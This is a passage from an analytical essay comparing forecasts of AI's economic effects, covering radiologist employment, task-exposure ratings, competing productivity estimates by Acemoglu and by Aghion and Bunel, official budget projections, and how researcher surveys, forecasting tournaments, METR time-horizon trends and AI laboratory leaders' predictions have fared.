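Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some, called interventional radiologists, carry out procedures. Smith (2025), in *Why do we still have so many radiologists?*, argues that the people who build AI models don't know what radiologists do. When radiologists spend less time reading scans, they can do more of this other work, which is roughly what Herpfer thinks has happened. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) reports that Potretzke, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic, helped develop an AI tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, and that she still interprets scans there.

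Law and payment rules also matter. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. If an AI misses a tumour, it is unclear who is responsible. However accurate the software was, a hospital that replaced its radiologists would lose its Medicare and Medicaid payments for scans and take on a legal risk of unknown size. Measuring accuracy on test images could not have revealed either problem, though anyone who had billed for a scan already knew about the payment rule.

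Demand for imaging has also grown, because doctors order more scans when they are faster and cheaper, and because an ageing population needs more of them. Caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, according to figures from the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. AI caused only part of this increase, and nobody has measured how much, so the growing number of radiologists is weak evidence that AI creates work for them. But it does show that a forecast that assumed a fixed number of scans was bound to be wrong.

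As a rough calculation, suppose radiologists spend 60 percent of their hours reading scans (an invented figure), and AI cuts reading time by 44 percent on every type of scan, as it did for Swedish mammograms. The same workload would then take 74 percent of the former hours. If scans and all the other work grew by 25 percent, the total would rise back to 92 percent, and a few more years of growth would cancel the remaining 8 percent reduction.

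Radiologists are not neutral judges of whether hospitals will keep needing them, because a profession under threat has reason to stress the work that a machine can't do. But the payment rule and the growth in caseloads are on record, and an outsider could have checked them in 2016. A forecaster can ask specialists which facts to look up without accepting their view of their own prospects. The same applies to biologists and other scientists when the forecast is about research.

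Hinton's forecast may also have contributed a little to the shortage that is now evidence against it. The resident physician who wrote the New Republic article knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist in Texas, worries that talk of replacement still discourages medical students. The effect is probably small because there is so much competition for places, but it is a drawback of basing career advice on a capability forecast alone.

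### Early or wrong

Defenders can reply that both forecasts were early rather than wrong. Gans agrees with Hinton that the direction was right. AI keeps improving at reading scans, and governments can change payment and liability rules once they trust the systems. Even Herpfer expects most jobs to be fairly safe only as long as AI cannot do all of their tasks. Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" runs until 2033, and the employment figures in Broady and colleagues end in 2024, before the most capable systems existed. A bookkeeper whose work required conversation was hard to replace in 2016 but may not be now.

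This reply is strong for the capability forecasts, where the 2013 ranking went wrong mainly by underestimating machines. It is weaker for employment. To his credit, Hinton gave a date, but by then the United States had more radiologists than before, and they were better paid. If his forecast was only too early, pay and vacancies should start to fall as AI reads more scans, but so far they have risen. For some decisions, a forecast that is too early is as harmful as a wrong one. A doctor who began a radiology residency in 2016 could have finished by 2022 and worked since then in a field that can't fill its posts. That doctor would have gained nothing from following Hinton's advice, even if software replaces every radiologist in 2045.

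## Growth estimates built on present AI capability

In 2023 researchers at OpenAI rated individual tasks, rather than whole occupations, for their exposure to language models, and economists soon used the ratings to estimate how much AI will add to productivity. The ratings cover only the language models of 2023 and software that developers could build on them, so these economists were accepting an AI laboratory's technical judgment but not a capability forecast. Anyone who uses the ratings for a ten-year estimate has to assume something about how AI will change over that period.

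### How OpenAI's researchers rated tasks

*Task exposure* is a rating of how much of an occupation's work a given AI system could do or speed up. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, worked with the 19,265 tasks in O\*NET, the database that Frey and Osborne had used. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI. Raters had to imagine a worker with access to a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, and put each task in one of three groups:

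- *Not exposed.* The model would save little or no time, or would make the result worse.
- *Directly exposed.* The model would cut the time needed by at least half, at the same quality.
- *Exposed with extra software.* The model alone would not halve the time, but software built on top of it could.

Work counted as "the same quality" if whoever received it wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50 percent threshold somewhat arbitrary. They set it high because they guessed that real savings would be smaller than the raters' estimates. They didn't tie the ratings to one model, but the abilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, strongly influenced the project.

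The authors labelled the activities that clearly required physical work. Contractors who had reviewed the output of earlier models for OpenAI labelled the rest, and GPT-4 separately rated every task. GPT-4 and the human raters put a task in the same group about two-thirds of the time.

| Tasks counted as exposed | Human raters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Those a language model speeds up on its own | 15 percent | 14 percent |
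| The same, plus half of those that need extra software | 31 percent | 35 percent |
| The same, plus all of those that need extra software | 47 percent | 56 percent |

The raters knew language models well but mostly did not know the occupations, and often they could not see which occupation an activity belonged to. O\*NET lists "execute sales or other financial transactions" for both casino cashiers, who hand over cash in person, and online merchants, who do everything on a computer. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that good ratings would require people who do these jobs or at least know them in depth. The ratings therefore have a milder form of the weakness in Hinton's advice about radiologists. It is milder because the raters judged only tasks and did not predict employment or the speed of adoption.

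### From exposed tasks to productivity

To get from tasks to the whole economy, economists use a result named after the economist Charles Hulten. Suppose typing up notes accounts for 5 percent of a clinic's costs, and AI makes the typing 10 percent cheaper. The clinic's total costs fall by 0.5 percent, which is 0.05 × 0.10. *Hulten's theorem* extends this reasoning to an entire economy:

TFP gain ≈ GDP share of the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

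The approximation is good for small changes. If AI made typing almost free, typing would account for almost none of the clinic's costs, and further improvement would save next to nothing. The formula also counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out new products and faster scientific research.

Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first circulated in 2024, applied the formula to the next ten years. Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, split each of its two terms in two, which gave him four inputs:

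1. *Exposure.* AI can speed up tasks that produce 19.9 percent of GDP. This comes from the OpenAI ratings.
2. *Profitability.* Firms will find AI worth paying for in 23 percent of those tasks. This comes from a 2024 study of computer vision, software that interprets images, by Svanberg and colleagues.
3. *Labour saving.* Where firms use AI, they save 27 percent of the labour cost. This is the average of two studies of workers with AI tools, one of people doing professional writing and one of customer-service staff.
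4. *Labour's share.* Labour makes up 57 percent of the cost of exposed tasks, so a saving on labour reduces the full cost by only that fraction.

The affected share of GDP is 0.199 × 0.23, or 4.6 percent. The average cost saving is 0.27 × 0.57, or 15.4 percent. Multiplying the two gives a TFP gain of about 0.7 percent over the whole decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online comparison of such estimates, lists a labour share of 53.5 percent for Acemoglu instead, which makes the total 0.66 percent. Acemoglu expects GDP to rise somewhat more than TFP, by 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

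Even the exposure figure depended partly on an economist's choice. It lies between OpenAI's narrowest measure, 15 percent of tasks, and its middle one, 31 percent, though they are only loosely comparable because Acemoglu needed a share of GDP and the raters counted tasks. He also set aside the raters' judgment about the size of the saving. They counted a task as exposed only if AI could halve the time it took, but Acemoglu used a saving of 27 percent, which researchers had measured among actual workers. With a 50 percent saving, the total would be 1.3 percent. His choice seems right, since a measured saving is better evidence than a rater's guess, and Eloundou and colleagues had expected the real savings to be lower.

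### A tenfold difference from one formula

Two French economists put different numbers into the same formula a few months later. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, estimated a TFP gain of 6.8 percent over ten years:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

Aghion's estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's. Both have won the Nobel prize in economics, so a lack of economic expertise can't explain the difference.

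| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Kind of judgment | Acemoglu's ten-year total with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 19.9 percent | 60 percent | Technical | 2.1 percent |
| Profitability | 23 percent | 50 percent | Technical and economic | 1.5 percent |
| Labour saving | 27 percent | 40 percent | Measured by economists, but dependent on the AI tool | 1.0 percent |
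| Labour's share | 57 percent | 57 percent | Economic | 0.7 percent |

Exposure accounts for the largest part of the gap. The two sides disagree about how to measure exposure to AI that already exists, so a better forecast of AI progress would not resolve the disagreement. Aghion and Bunel took their 60 percent figure from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who compared AI with the abilities that jobs require rather than with a list of tasks. A task-based study by Gmyrek and colleagues found 18.5 percent for advanced countries, close to Acemoglu's figure. Aghion and Bunel also had to assume that the exposed share of GDP is about the same as the exposed share of tasks.

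Profitability depends on the price of computing, which AI researchers track, and on wages and the size of firms, which economists know more about. Svanberg and colleagues found that AI would pay for itself in 23 percent of vision tasks at current costs. Aghion and Bunel's strongest correction is that using this figure for a whole decade assumes AI won't get cheaper. They cite an estimate that computing costs have been falling by 22 percent a year. At that rate, the profitable share would reach about 50 percent within ten years. If costs fell by 50 percent a year, it would reach about 80 percent. They add that computer vision may be a poor guide to language models, which have improved faster on some tests.

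The estimates of labour savings differ because the two sides counted different sets of studies. Acemoglu averaged 40 percent for writing and 14 percent for customer service. He left out a study in which programmers gained 55.8 percent because he considered its task too narrowly defined. Aghion and Bunel included that study and used about 25 percent for customer service, which was, in their reading, where the gain settled after the first month. Their three figures average 40 percent. All of these figures come from early AI tools, so this input also depends on the technology, even though economists measured it.

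Aghion and Bunel don't put much weight on a single number. They combine the lowest values they found in the literature, then the highest, and get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. They also tried a method that needs no information about AI's abilities. Productivity growth in Europe rose by 1.3 points a year when electricity spread through industry in the 1920s, and in the United States by 0.8 points during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. If AI has an effect of similar size, it will add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year. This method avoids the argument over exposure, but it assumes that AI will matter about as much as electricity or computers, which is most of what the forecast was supposed to establish.

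Anthropic, another AI laboratory, has supplied data for the same type of calculation. Its Economic Index, which records how people use its Claude models, led to an estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, as adhikars11 (2026) reports in *AI Economics*. Companies that sell AI have an interest in high figures, which is a reason to check their data. But OpenAI's ratings went into one of the lowest growth estimates any economist has published. That estimate depended far more on the three other inputs and on which of OpenAI's measures the economist chose.

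### The missing improvement

Cunningham's more basic objection to both papers is that they "effectively assume that AI will not get any better" and, like most academic forecasts, simply extend existing capabilities. Neither paper argues that progress will stop, but Acemoglu's four inputs all describe AI as researchers had observed it by early 2024, and they stay fixed over the decade.

The objection is a little unfair to Aghion and Bunel, who assume that AI gets 22 percent cheaper each year. But their estimate doesn't allow for AI becoming able to do anything new, and the savings for workers who use it never exceed 40 percent.

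*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu also leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the macroeconomy, even though he claims to cover its macroeconomic effects in general. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge a similar limitation in their own estimates, which exclude any help AI gives to research. They argue that cheaper production raises growth only until the whole economy has adopted AI, whereas faster discovery could raise it permanently.

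How much would better AI change Acemoglu's result? The simplest test is to raise the exposed share and leave the other inputs alone.

| Exposed share of GDP | Basis | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | OpenAI's human raters, language model alone | 0.5 percent |
| 19.9 percent | Acemoglu | 0.7 percent |
| 47 percent | OpenAI's human raters, with all extra software | 1.7 percent |
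| 56 percent | GPT-4's ratings, with all extra software | 2.0 percent |
| 100 percent | AI can speed up every task in the economy | 3.5 percent |

Applying OpenAI's task shares to GDP gives only rough estimates, but the last row doesn't depend on them. If AI could speed up every task, TFP would still rise by only 3.5 percent in ten years, or about 0.35 percentage points a year. Even if an AI researcher convinced Acemoglu that exposure will grow fivefold, that alone would not lead him to expect rapid growth.

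In practice, better AI would raise other inputs too. A more capable model makes fewer errors, so more firms find it worth paying for, and each worker who uses it saves more time. If exposure, profitability and the labour saving each doubled, the total would rise eightfold, to 5.6 percent. Leaving progress out of the estimate matters so much because a capability forecast would affect three of the four inputs, which the formula multiplies together.

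Acemoglu's estimate is careful and useful as a conditional forecast for a future in which AI stays at its early-2024 level. But he offers it as an expectation for the next decade, which amounts to giving that future a probability of 100 percent. Suppose instead, using invented probabilities, that AI researchers gave it 20 percent and gave the future with all three inputs doubled 80 percent. The expected gain would then be (0.2 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 5.6), or 4.6 percent, more than six times Acemoglu's figure.

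### Acemoglu's defence

Acemoglu answered the point about progress in a 2024 commentary, *Don't Believe the AI Hype*. He argues that nobody can predict with any confidence what AI will do in 20 or 30 years, but that most economic effects within the next ten years must come from "existing technologies and improvements to them", because new inventions take a long time to spread.

The slow payoff from electricity gives this argument some support. Factories first had to abandon the central shaft that drove all their machines and rearrange the floor around separate motors. An AI system invented in 2032 might likewise do little for productivity by 2034. But Aghion and Bunel draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. They date modern machine learning from the 1990s, so a thirty-year delay would end about now.

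The defence is also weaker for software than for factory machinery. A firm that already uses a chatbot can get next year's model through the same subscription, without rebuilding anything. Slow adoption delays a firm's first use of AI, but it doesn't stop the product from improving afterwards. Acemoglu mentions improvements to existing technologies in his argument but doesn't include any in his calculation.

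In July 2024 Acemoglu told The Irish Times, for *Doubts creep in that generative AI can reverse stagnation of western productivity*, that he would change his mind if AI actually automated 40 percent of a typical worker's tasks. That is a demanding test, since he estimates that AI affects 4.6 percent of the economy, and even Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply only 30 percent (0.60 × 0.50). If AI did reach 40 percent, with the same saving on each task, Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of 6.2 percent over ten years, close to Aghion and Bunel's result.

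Acemoglu published the paper in the journal *Economic Policy* in 2025 and kept its conclusion that the effects will be modest. In November 2026 the MIT Stone Center, which he helps direct, still listed his 2024 inputs under his name. It listed them beside a calculator where readers can enter their own numbers, with a note that estimates may change as AI research advances.

Economic data up to mid-2026 fit Acemoglu's view but don't confirm it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far. It attributes the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly to causes that predate generative AI (models that produce text, images or code). Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, which supports Acemoglu on the speed of adoption. But the small effect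 so far is weak evidence about the rest of the decade, because with so little use, either set of inputs would imply a small effect by now.

### What official and policy forecasters assume

Economists at international and budget institutions have produced estimates between Acemoglu's and Aghion and Bunel's, and they also concentrate on how far AI spreads. Filippucci, Gal and Schief of the OECD estimate that AI could add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points to annual TFP growth over ten years. According to their abstract, which the Japanese blogger himaginary (2025) quotes in *奇跡か伝説か?*, their first step follows Acemoglu in combining measured savings on particular tasks with exposure ratings. They therefore also start from AI that researchers have already tested.

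The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI's boost to annual growth to peak at 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) lists the group's cumulative gain as 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3 percent by 2055, with gradual diffusion and cautious adoption. These figures may be unreliable, because the same table gives a range for Aghion and Bunel that doesn't match their paper. If the figures are right, the boost averages less than 0.1 points a year after 2035. Growth would slow this way if firms were finishing adopting a fixed technology, but the boost could last much longer if AI kept improving.

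The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), whose projections Congress uses to plan taxes and spending, included AI in its February 2026 outlook. CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as generative AI becomes "more widely adopted", so its stated reason is wider use rather than better models. According to Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget*, AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to CBO's projected productivity growth, and the previous outlook had not highlighted generative AI. CBO expects output in 2036 to be 1 percent higher than it would be without AI, as Bove (2026) reports in *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*. CBO also lists growth from AI among the main uncertainties in its forecast.

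| Estimate | Added productivity growth per year | What changes during the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | AI spreads to the tasks where it already pays |
| CBO | 0.1 | More firms adopt generative AI |
| Penn Wharton | 0.1 to 0.2 at the peak | Adoption rises gradually |
| OECD economists | 0.3 to 0.9 | AI spreads, with savings based on existing studies |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | 0.68 | AI spreads and computing gets cheaper |

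None of these descriptions includes AI that learns to do new kinds of work, which is the main difference from models such as GATE, where capability rises over time. A small allowance for AI is a cautious choice for a budget office, since a government that plans for growth it doesn't get will have borrowed too much. But the choice has a large effect on projected debt. CBO projects federal debt of 120 percent of GDP in 2036. If AI raised output by 7 percent, roughly what Aghion and Bunel's estimate implies, instead of 1 percent, the same debt would be about 113 percent of GDP, even before counting any extra tax revenue.

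## How capability forecasts from AI researchers and laboratories have fared

Acemoglu's estimate leaves out any improvement in AI during the forecast period. An economist who wants to include it needs a capability forecast. The main sources are surveys of AI researchers, forecasting tournaments, trends in test results, and the people who run AI laboratories. Enough time has passed to check some forecasts from each. Researchers and professional forecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of progress, while laboratory leaders have mostly overestimated it, though by a smaller margin.

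### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey took place in autumn 2023 and is reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues when AI would reach various milestones. Each person gave three dates, with a probability for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves.

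In two separate questions, the survey asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they could do the same for every *occupation*. The table shows the year by which respondents saw a 50 percent chance of each, for this survey and two earlier ones in the series.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
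| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

These answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, yet the dates from the 2023 survey are 69 years apart. Both questions included an instruction to consider feasibility and not adoption, so slow diffusion shouldn't explain the gap. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it, but respondents may have thought about adoption anyway. The occupation question also came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and picturing a surgeon may make full automation seem further off.

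An economist could easily misread the later date. Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", but the question explicitly excluded deployment. Anyone who reads the date their way will wrongly conclude that AI researchers expect diffusion to take about seventy years, because the question was not about diffusion.

The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. For machines beating people at every task, the first group's 50 percent date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. An economist forecasting growth over the next 25 years would therefore include such machines only if they used the first group's date.

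The largest known error is in mathematics. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous questions each with a million-dollar prize. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 researchers put the date at about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and it seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem that September. The newer forecast was therefore about 28 years too late for an event that was less than two years away.

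Respondents also gave AI at least an even chance of fine-tuning a language model on its own by 2028. AI has probably done this already. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports results from a test of machine-learning problems, one of which is fine-tuning a small language model. By the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly above human experts on the five problems it attempted.

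Milestones that came later than researchers predicted are harder to find, partly because a forecast for 2045 can be proved too late as soon as the milestone is reached, but can't be proved too early until 2045. Researchers put installing the electrical wiring in a new house 17 years away, for example, and it could still arrive late. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, they moved 11 of 32 milestones later and 21 earlier.

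AI researchers' ranking of occupations repeats a mistake from Frey and Osborne's 2013 study. When Grace and colleagues asked them for a job that would be among the last to become automatable, the most common type of answer was computer and mathematical work. AI researchers may overrate how hard it is to automate work like their own.

### The 2022 tournament and the panel that followed

The *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared subject experts with *superforecasters*, generalists with a measured record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the two groups as having different claims to knowledge about the future. From June to October 2022, 169 people, roughly half from each group, answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They worked through four stages of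 forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

Outcomes are now known for 38 of the 172 questions. Four of those 38 concern AI capability, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
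| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Average | 9.7 percent | 24.6 percent |

Unlikely things sometimes happen, so a single low probability given to an event that then occurred is weak evidence of a bad forecast. All four errors here were in the same direction, but they are not independent evidence, because rapid progress in language models would raise all of these scores together.

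On the AI questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, which favours deferring to them. But the superforecasters were more accurate on the climate questions. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, while the actual price was $7.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air by more than superforecasters did. In both fields the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, and this made them more accurate only about AI. Across all the short-run questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

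Neither group's individual forecasters did better than a simple formula that continued the existing trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but even the medians didn't clearly beat the formula. This weakens the case for adopting expert judgment, since the formula is free and requires no judgment about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey from April and May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The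 median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

The 2050 date assumes that the panelists eventually agree, so it leaves out the 20 percent chance that they never do. For the overall probability to reach 50 percent, the probability conditional on agreement has to reach 62.5 percent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The median expert's conditional probability was 50 percent for 2050 and 75 percent for 2065, so the overall even-odds date falls somewhere in the late 2050s. An economist who used 2050 instead would be several years too early by the experts' own forecasts.

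LEAP also misreported a number that economists might want to use directly. *Introducing LEAP* gave the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23 percent. But the panelists had estimated what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match in 2030. A panelist could be certain that 23 percent would choose it and still think the scenario had almost no chance of happening, so economists could not have used the figure as the scenario's probability when calculating expected growth. The institute corrected its report after readers objected.

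LEAP's members have again underestimated the pace of progress on short-term questions. The median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. However, the problems change over time, and later sets may be harder.

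People who follow AI closely have done better over a single year. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter and its social media posts. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. They were also close on a machine-learning test, but seven points too high on a programming test, 13 too low on a computer-use test and 20 too low on a hacking test. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members, forecast 32 percent on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, a year later. The best score had reached 94 percent by September 2026.

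The 421 forecasters did worst on a question about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Their forecast was almost half too low, even though they were among the people most enthusiastic about AI.

### Extrapolating from past progress

If simple trends do as well as experts, economists need a trend in something that matters for work. The best-known candidate comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the procedure:

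1. Skilled people do a set of software and research tasks while METR records how long they take. The original tasks ran from one second to 16 hours.
2. The AI model attempts each task about eight times.
3. A statistical curve relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon, where the model succeeds four times in five, is shorter.

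The curve has the same shape as Frey and Osborne's. The chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*)), where *f* = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*). Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *a* measures how capable the model is, and *b* measures how quickly it gets worse as tasks get longer, since each doubling of *t* lowers *f* by *b*.

The required success rate may matter more to an economist than the headline number. Suppose *b* is 0.7 (an invented value) and a model has a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours. If the curve holds that far out, its horizon is about 3 hours at 80 percent, about 39 minutes at 95 percent and less than 8 minutes at 99 percent. A programmer who can check the output may accept 50 percent, but a hospital that needs 99 percent could rely on the model only for much shorter tasks. This is one way a correct capability forecast can lead to a wrong forecast of adoption.

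The 50 percent horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024. In two years, a five-hour horizon would grow to 54 hours at the slower rate and 320 hours, or eight working weeks, at the faster one.

Recent results fit the faster rate better. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra, who now works at METR, expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In March, Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too conservative.

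LEAP's members made a similar mistake. In spring 2026, when the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert also expected an 80 percent horizon of eight hours in 2030. Eight hours is only about 1.4 doublings from the Mythos result, or ten months of growth at the slower historical rate. Growth would have to slow sharply for the 2030 forecast to be right, which is possible, but forecasters have expected a slowdown several times already and it hasn't happened.

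METR's measurements are less precise than the smooth graph suggests. The error range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the task set contains few very long tasks and METR often has to guess how long they would take people. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the task set in January, and the new estimates mostly stayed within the old error ranges. But by then the best models could complete nearly all the tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that progress was also becoming harder to measure.

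A bigger worry is that the tasks may not resemble actual jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing the graph as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, because the tasks behind it are unrealistic. They are self-contained pieces of software work with a clear test of success. Epoch AI makes the same point about METR's machine-learning problems, which give quick feedback and rarely require doing several things at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

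In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

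The tasks came from one small research organisation, and an average of 82 percent is not a failure. But an economist with only the benchmark index would have expected the two models to be equally useful, and they weren't. METR's November update supports the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some abilities but remained weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

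The trend has been a good guide to software tasks that a computer can check, and a better one than most experts' opinions. It may be of little use for work where nobody can quickly tell a good result from a bad one. Using it to forecast the whole economy requires an estimate of how much work is of each type, which field specialists are better placed to make than METR is.

### What laboratory leaders predicted

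Laboratory leaders have made the boldest predictions that come with a date. The table lists the best-known ones from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI.

| Prediction | Date given | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025: the first AI agents may join the workforce and materially change what companies produce | 2025 | Agents spread in programming, but most firms still used AI lightly or not at all |
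| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90 percent of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed for code in general, though Amodei later said it was true inside Anthropic |
| Amodei, October 2024: AI smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields could come as early as 2026 | 2026 or later | AI has solved famous mathematics problems but falls short of employees on open-ended work |
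| Altman, October 2025: AI can do the work of a research intern | September 2026 | Depends on what an intern has to be able to do |
| Altman, October 2025: a fully automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts both the coding and workforce predictions as missed and finds that only one of the five settled forecasts on its list came true. The score is low partly because the site collects the "loudest" forecasts.

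Several of the predictions are too vague to grade. Altman said only that agents *may* join the workforce, and Amodei that powerful AI *could* come as early as 2026, so neither statement would be false if nothing had happened. "90 percent of code" could mean all the code in the world or the code at one company, and the claim came true much sooner for the company. Economists have to decide what such a forecast means before they can use it in a model, and the interpretation they choose may change the result more than the forecast date does.

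Even so, the leaders were closer than their critics expected. Todd suggests that when a laboratory leader predicts something within six months, it should be expected in six to 18. Todd has argued for years that AI may advance quickly and may judge the leaders kindly, but the size of the errors supports the point. Amodei's coding forecast was about a year too early, while the median AI researcher's forecast for the mathematics problem was 28 years too late. The comparison is not quite fair, because within two years of being made, a forecast for the following September cannot miss by as much as one for 2054.

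*AI 2027*, a more detailed forecast, shows the same pattern. It is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its writers, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace they had described, and later raised the figure to about 75 percent. At 75 percent, something the scenario places a year away takes 16 months. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. Its figure was $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

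### What laboratories know and what they gain

The best reason to listen to laboratories is that they see their models first. METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and recorded its observations on 23 September 2026, but the public could not read them until 9 November. METR (2026) judged that the model was a substantial advance on checkable tasks but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

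A lead of a few weeks or months is valuable for predicting next year's models but nearly worthless for predicting those of 2040. The exception is evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, which could change the whole path of progress. METR investigated this inside Anthropic in the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main result, which is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase.

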